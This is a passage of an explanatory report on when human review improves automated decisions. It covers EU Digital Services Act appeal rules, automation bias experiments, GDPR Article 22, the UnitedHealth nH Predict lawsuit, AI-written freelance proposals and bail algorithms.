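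Users who win may still get no remedy, because the dispute bodies cannot impose a binding settlement. User Rights reports that platforms ended up handling the content as it had recommended in 64.9% of cases.

### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

The EU regulates who may decide an appeal. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024 with some exemptions, gives users at least six months to complain about a decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Article 20 requires platforms to handle these complaints promptly and without discrimination, reverse unjustified decisions and give reasons. Paragraph 6, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

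This clearly rules out a system that no employee oversees. It is less clear whether a person must look at every complaint. If software answered all the appeals and experts checked one in a hundred a week later, Griffin and Stallman would consider the system lawful as long as the experts' findings improved it. They point out that the Act requires "supervision", and that Recital 58, part of the explanatory introduction, makes complaint-handling systems subject to human review and does not mention individual complaints.

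The wording of paragraph 6 supports the opposite reading. The decisions it refers to are the answers platforms send to individual users. In the example, software alone produced 99 of every 100 answers, so those answers appear to rest solely on automated means. No court seems to have settled the question. Even under the stricter reading, a platform could comply by having a reviewer spend ten seconds on each case.

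That last possibility is why Griffin and Stallman prefer the looser reading. If reviewers had to look at everything, automation bias could lead them to correct few errors. A small, well-paid team that studied a sample could find the fault behind a whole group of errors. However, Griffin and Stallman make an exception for bans. They think someone who loses all access to a platform should be able to appeal to a person and have a real exchange with them, unless the account was spam or a duplicate. So even these critics of universal human review are close to the volunteer moderators' position on ban appeals.

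Platforms must also let users choose a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* explains. In the EU, Meta can therefore offer its assistant first but must provide another way to get in touch. Separately, data protection law restricts some wholly automated decisions.

### Small platforms and volunteer moderators

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* exempts small companies from Article 20. These are generally firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The exemption does not cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

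Reddit is too big for the exemption, but the Act probably does not apply to most subreddit bans. Article 20 covers decisions a platform's provider makes because content is illegal or breaks its terms and conditions. A volunteer who bans someone for a low-effort joke is not the provider, and the subreddit's rule is not part of Reddit's contract with its users. On this reading, the moderators of r/pics could let software decide every appeal without breaching Article 20, and those who decide appeals themselves are doing more than it requires.

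There is also a case for applying the Act, because Reddit writes the rules that moderators must follow, requires them to allow appeals and can overturn their decisions. That case would be stronger if a model that Reddit supplied and ran, like the one in Rules Hub, imposed the ban or rejected the appeal. A court would then have to decide whether to attribute the decision to the volunteers who wrote the rule or to the company whose software applied it. Volunteers who run their own Mastodon servers provide the platform themselves, but nearly all would be small enough for the exemption.

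### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has acted against Meta over its appeals process, though not over who decides the appeals. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and in October 2025 announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that users could not explain their side or attach evidence. The reviewer therefore has only the information that was available the first time, which is close to what the Oversight Board objected to.

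Meta offered changes, and the Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to give their reasons in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). That should help people whose posts need context, such as someone who quoted a slur to criticise it, but it does not ensure that a person will read their explanation.

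The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It repeated this limit in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an announcement about scam advertisements. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency rules. It does not seem to have fined any company for leaving appeals to software, so platforms have little guidance on how much human involvement is enough.

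The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 20. Whether a banned user can appeal, and to whom, depends mostly on the platform's terms of service. In its blog post *YouTube Account Deactivation Signals the Rise of AI-Only Moderation*, the law firm Traverse Legal warns creators that YouTube's terms allow it to close a channel without manual review. Courts have also usually protected platforms from lawsuits over what they remove. American users may still get a human reviewer, but usually only because the company chooses to provide one.

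## When does human review improve an automated decision, inside moderation and beyond it?

Reviewers improve automated decisions only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. This applies both to employees who supervise appeals under the Digital Services Act and to volunteers who insist on the final say. The main obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

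### How often people correct a wrong recommendation

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment in which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Each participant went through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. A third worked without help. Another third had an AI assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. The rest had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any. Everyone with an assistant got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

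When the advice was correct, 86.7% of people who saw a single recommendation chose the right provision, as did 82.0% of those who saw arguments. Chance could explain that difference. When the advice was wrong, 46% of people who saw a recommendation chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments. The arguments also favoured the wrong provision in these cases, so people probably did better because the assistant had not already picked an answer for them. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when it was close to the right answer.

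These rates make it possible to estimate when review is worthwhile. Suppose software gets a share a of its decisions right. Reviewers keep a share k of the right decisions and correct a share c of the wrong ones. After review, the share of right decisions is

ka + c(1 − a)

This is an improvement on the software alone only if

c(1 − a) > (1 − k)a

The left side is the share of decisions that reviewers correct, and the right side is the share they change from correct to incorrect. The table applies the experiment's rates to 100 decisions by software of varying quality.

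| Software alone gets right | After review, with a single recommendation | After review, with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 79 |
| 75 | 77 | 80 |
| 90 | 83 | 81 |

Reviewers like these would do harm once the software was right more than about 80% of the time. But the participants were lay people answering legal questions, and moderators who know their own rules could do much better. On the other hand, people may check less carefully when software is nearly always right.

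Human review that lowers accuracy when it covers every decision can raise it when it covers only appeals. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 bans were wrong, and all 100 were among the 200 that users appealed. If the reviewers who saw a single recommendation checked all 1,000 bans, the number of right decisions would fall from 900 to 826. If they checked only the 200 appeals, it would rise to 933, because half of those bans were wrong and the reviewers would have fewer correct bans to overturn by mistake.

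Real appeals may include far fewer deserving cases. In 2021, r/pics granted 129 of every 1,000 appeals. If that share deserved to succeed, software that denied every appeal would make 129 mistakes per 1,000. The same reviewers would correct 59 of these but wrongly grant 116 other appeals. Review would then be worthwhile only if keeping out a deserving user were at least about twice as bad as letting an undeserving one back in. Many moderators might accept that trade-off, since they can ban an undeserving user again.

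### Experts, effort and time pressure

Volunteer moderators have reason to check automated decisions more carefully than people in a paid experiment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that people who moderate their own communities may be less prone to it. A contractor who must clear a quota of posts from strangers has more in common with the Mechanical Turk workers.

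Wrong automated advice can mislead even experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned 38 correct judgements about whether the figure was above 25% after seeing wrong advice, and fixed 29 wrong ones after seeing correct advice. Time pressure made their errors larger but did not make them give in to wrong advice more often.

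The 38 reversals are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so this figure is not comparable to the 54% of people who chose wrongly after a single bad recommendation in the reporting experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, put automation bias at 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, counting only cases where people followed incorrect advice. The experiment could not measure mistakes people make by doing nothing because a system has not alerted them. Moderators risk this second kind of mistake whenever software hides an appeal, as AppealMod does until the user finishes the form.

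Small obstacles can discourage people from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. An appeals tool that lets a moderator uphold a ban with one click but asks for a written reason to lift it would therefore encourage wrongful denials. Asking for a reason either way would be fairer, though it would take longer.

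### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made without human involvement, and others require the involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rely on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence he reviewed suggested that people mostly cannot.

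He concludes from this that an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm it could not otherwise justify by promising that an employee will check the results. The promise reassures the public but does not fix the algorithm. When the system later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who failed to intervene. The same could happen in a subreddit that told users "a moderator reviews every appeal" while its moderators approved whatever the software suggested.

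Green would make institutions, not individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee software depends on the conditions. Experts do better on familiar tasks, and presenting the same wrong advice differently raised accuracy from 46% to 74%. This weakens Green's first claim but leaves most of his second intact, because an organisation can still advertise human review without giving reviewers the conditions they need. Green already asks agencies for evidence that their oversight works, and experiments like these could supply it.

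Another reply is that institutional approval of a tool cannot correct its individual mistakes. A community may have excellent reasons to adopt a tool that still misclassifies someone's joke, and that user needs a way to get the decision changed. Reviewing individual cases can also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving a banned user someone to talk to. These are reasons to combine Green's approach with individual review.

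Moderators could test their own oversight before adopting a tool. They could take 200 old appeals that several of them had decided carefully and attach a recommendation to each, with 20 deliberately wrong. A colleague who had not seen the appeals would then review them. If the colleague caught only five of the 20 errors, the team would know that its review was likely to miss most of the tool's mistakes.

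### What makes a final say real

Reviewers can fix a mistake only if they have time to notice it, authority to reverse it, and information that the software lacked or processed incorrectly. They also need enough independence from the first decision to avoid simply repeating it.

Griffin and Stallman pointed out that quotas can leave platform reviewers too little time for anything but obvious errors. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green made a similar point to the Financial Times about bans on Gmail accounts, saying that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases. Volunteers set their own pace, so they can spend half an hour on one difficult appeal, but they may then have no time for the next one. The r/pics team left many appeals unanswered.

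Human review is more likely to improve an automated decision when the reviewer has the authority to change it. A volunteer moderator can usually lift a ban without asking a manager. Platform reviewers may have to follow a detailed policy and choose from a short list of penalties, and some may fear looking bad if they disagree with the system too often. If an employer punishes reviewers for overruling the software, they are unlikely to do so even when they have the formal right.

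A reviewer who sees only what the software saw is likely to be wrong in many of the same cases. Volunteer moderators can also read the user's history and their colleagues' notes, and they can ask questions. Software could use much of this information too, so the volunteers' advantage will shrink as appeals tools improve. Platform reviewers have often had only the post and the rule, although Meta's new commitments in the EU should give its reviewers the user's side as well.

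**Independence** is where volunteers are weakest, because the moderator who hears an appeal may have imposed the ban. A large platform can more easily give the case to someone else, but a new reviewer who reads the software's verdict first is not fully independent either. Having reviewers record their own judgement beforehand may help, although the medical experts did this and some still abandoned correct answers. The records at least show how often the software changes reviewers' minds, and in which direction.

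These conditions can conflict. A colleague from another community would be more independent than the moderator who imposed the ban, but would know less about the user and the local rules. The original moderator could explain the context in a note and leave the decision to the colleague.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law also has to distinguish real human review from a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

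In 2018 guidance, EU data protection authorities rejected the idea that an organisation could get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve every result without reading it. They said that human involvement must be meaningful, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a 2023 case about Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had been involved, but the court was not persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic.

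On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. After a lender refused a person a loan, that person asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline because it considered the details a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied the score and the lender decided how to use it.

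The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, applicants would lose much of their protection, because the lender could not explain a calculation that only SCHUFA understood.

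By the same reasoning, a software recommendation to reject an appeal could legally count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. Article 22 would still apply only if the ban affected the user significantly enough. A couple who lose the accounts they use to teach nearly a million followers have a much stronger argument than someone who can no longer post pictures in one subreddit.

The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement alone cannot settle the question, because reviewers might accept 98% of recommendations without reading any, or because they read them all and 98% were right. To tell which, a regulator would have to look at what reviewers did when the software was wrong.

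### UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the cost of a wrongful denial

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth raises the moderators' worry about false positives in health insurance, where a mistake can do far more damage. It concerns Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, and a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar past patients.

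The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a prominent critic of health insurers.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. The plaintiffs also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate because patients who appealed won over 90% of the time, and that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials until people gave up. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum subsidiary told Becker's,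 in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, that qualified physicians decide what care is medically necessary and that nH Predict only helps plan recovery.

No court has found that the allegations are true. In its ruling of 13 February 2025, the court had to assume they were while it decided which claims could continue. It dismissed five of the seven because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so the case now depends largely on whether people actually made the final decisions.

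Outside the lawsuit, Becker's reports that a Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the company behind it. The rise does not show how many denials were wrong. Potter also cites a report on internal documents from naviHealth, which set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, an employee could have extended one person's stay only by shortening another's. Such a target would leave employees little authority to act on what they learned about a patient.

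The 90% figure covers only denials that patients challenged, though it has circulated online as the tool's overall error rate. The plaintiffs say about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have tested the other 99,800. UnitedHealth Group also says in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the plaintiffs' figures appear to include plans from other insurers.

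Figures for the whole industry are less extreme but still worrying. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of the time, so at least 300,000 denials, or nearly one in ten, were overturned. Some insurers may have reversed a denial because a doctor sent new information, so not every reversal means that the first decision was careless.

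An estimate based on similar patients may be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about one person. A doctor who examines the patient can see that a fracture is healing slowly, much as a moderator who reads the thread can see that an insult was a joke. But a mistake about medical coverage can do much more harm than a mistaken ban. A banned user loses little by returning to a subreddit a month later, while a patient whose insurer stops paying must find the money at once or go without care. If the injury gets worse in the meantime, a later refund cannot undo the damage.

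On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the lawsuit ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, including the pay and performance records of employees who worked on these cases, but not the tool's source code. No court has certified the lawsuit as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the lawsuit should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

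### Job applications after AI writing tools

The moderators' other objection was that users learn which answers a reviewer wants. Job applications are good evidence of what happens when software can easily produce those answers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers respond with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

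They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, including whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. A proposal almost identical to another by the same person scored zero on the questions about tailoring. They estimated effort from the time between a freelancer's first look at the job and the application.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. On jobs worth $30 to $250, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a freelancer's chances of getting the job as much as a $26 price cut. This made sense because better-tailored proposals usually took more effort, and freelancers who made it were more likely to complete the job successfully.

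After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. Moderators should expect long, remorseful appeals to become less informative in the same way, which fits the model of strategic classification.

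Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by fitting a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulating hiring without the proposals, which left employers with only prices and public profiles. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%. The real effects could be smaller if employers still learn something from proposals.

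Proposals on Freelancer.com lost value even though people made the hiring decisions. Human review would not protect the value of a written apology either if moderators read only the apology. They also need evidence a chatbot could not have written for the user.

Not every record will provide that evidence. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, a freelancer's visible profile, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Moderators may have better evidence, at least for older accounts, because the history shows how the person behaves towards others, which is what moderators are trying to judge.

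### Where the moderators' reasons apply

The moderators' objections apply best to systems where the meaning of a case depends on context the software lacks, a wrongful denial does serious harm, and applicants can learn the rule and fake what it requires. A human reviewer is especially useful if they can also ask questions and check the answers, but few systems have all of these features.

| Decision | Does it depend on missing context? | Cost of a wrongful denial | Can applicants fake what the rule requires? | Can a reviewer ask questions? |
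|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban appeal about a joke | Yes | Moderate | Yes, if it is an apology | Yes |
| Care after an injury | Often | Very high | Hardly | Yes, and a doctor can examine the patient |
| Freelance job | Partly | Usually low, since there are other jobs | Yes, if it is a tailored proposal | Yes, by private message |
| Block on accounts under 30 days old | No | Low | Only with another account | There is little to ask |

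The two objections do not always apply together. Patients cannot change their injuries to get a claim approved, so the case for human review of their care depends on context and harm. The reviewer therefore mainly needs medical information and the authority to act on it. On Freelancer.com, wrongful denials usually do little damage, but applicants can easily imitate the signal that employers relied on. Employers therefore need a test that a chatbot cannot pass for the applicant, such as a short paid trial.

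The moderators' reasons for resisting automation are weak when the criteria are clear and both the facts and any mistakes are easy to check and correct. Suppose a subreddit blocks accounts less than 30 days old, and a user complains that theirs is 45 days old. Software can look up the date and remove the block within a second. A moderator would take longer and might misread the date. Telling users the rule does no harm, because the honest way to meet it is to wait. A person is still useful for requests that fall outside the rule, such as one from a new user who urgently needs help from a support group.

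### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Automated decisions can also be better when the stakes are high. In American bail cases, a judge decides whether a defendant stays in jail before trial, and some courts give judges an algorithm's recommendation based on the defendant's record and other data. Judges can overrule it and often have information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks, so they seem to meet most of the conditions for real review.

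*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges made better decisions when they overruled an algorithm. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers relied on differences between judges who handle comparable cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events.

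Most of these judges would have made better decisions by following the algorithm, as the study measured them by misconduct before trial, such as failing to appear in court. That measure does not cover everything that matters about jailing someone who has not been convicted, and a person may reasonably want a judge to hear them even if an algorithm predicts more accurately. Still, authority and access to extra information were not enough to make most judges' overrides useful.

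Volunteer moderators could resemble either group of judges. Like the successful 10%, they tend to look for information beyond the appeal, but a moderator who is still angry about an insult may overreact as the other judges did. A team could find out by having software record a recommendation for each appeal without showing it to anyone. After six months, the moderators could count how many of the users they had let back in against the software's advice broke the rules again. They would learn less about the users they had turned away, unless they gave some borderline cases a second chance at random.
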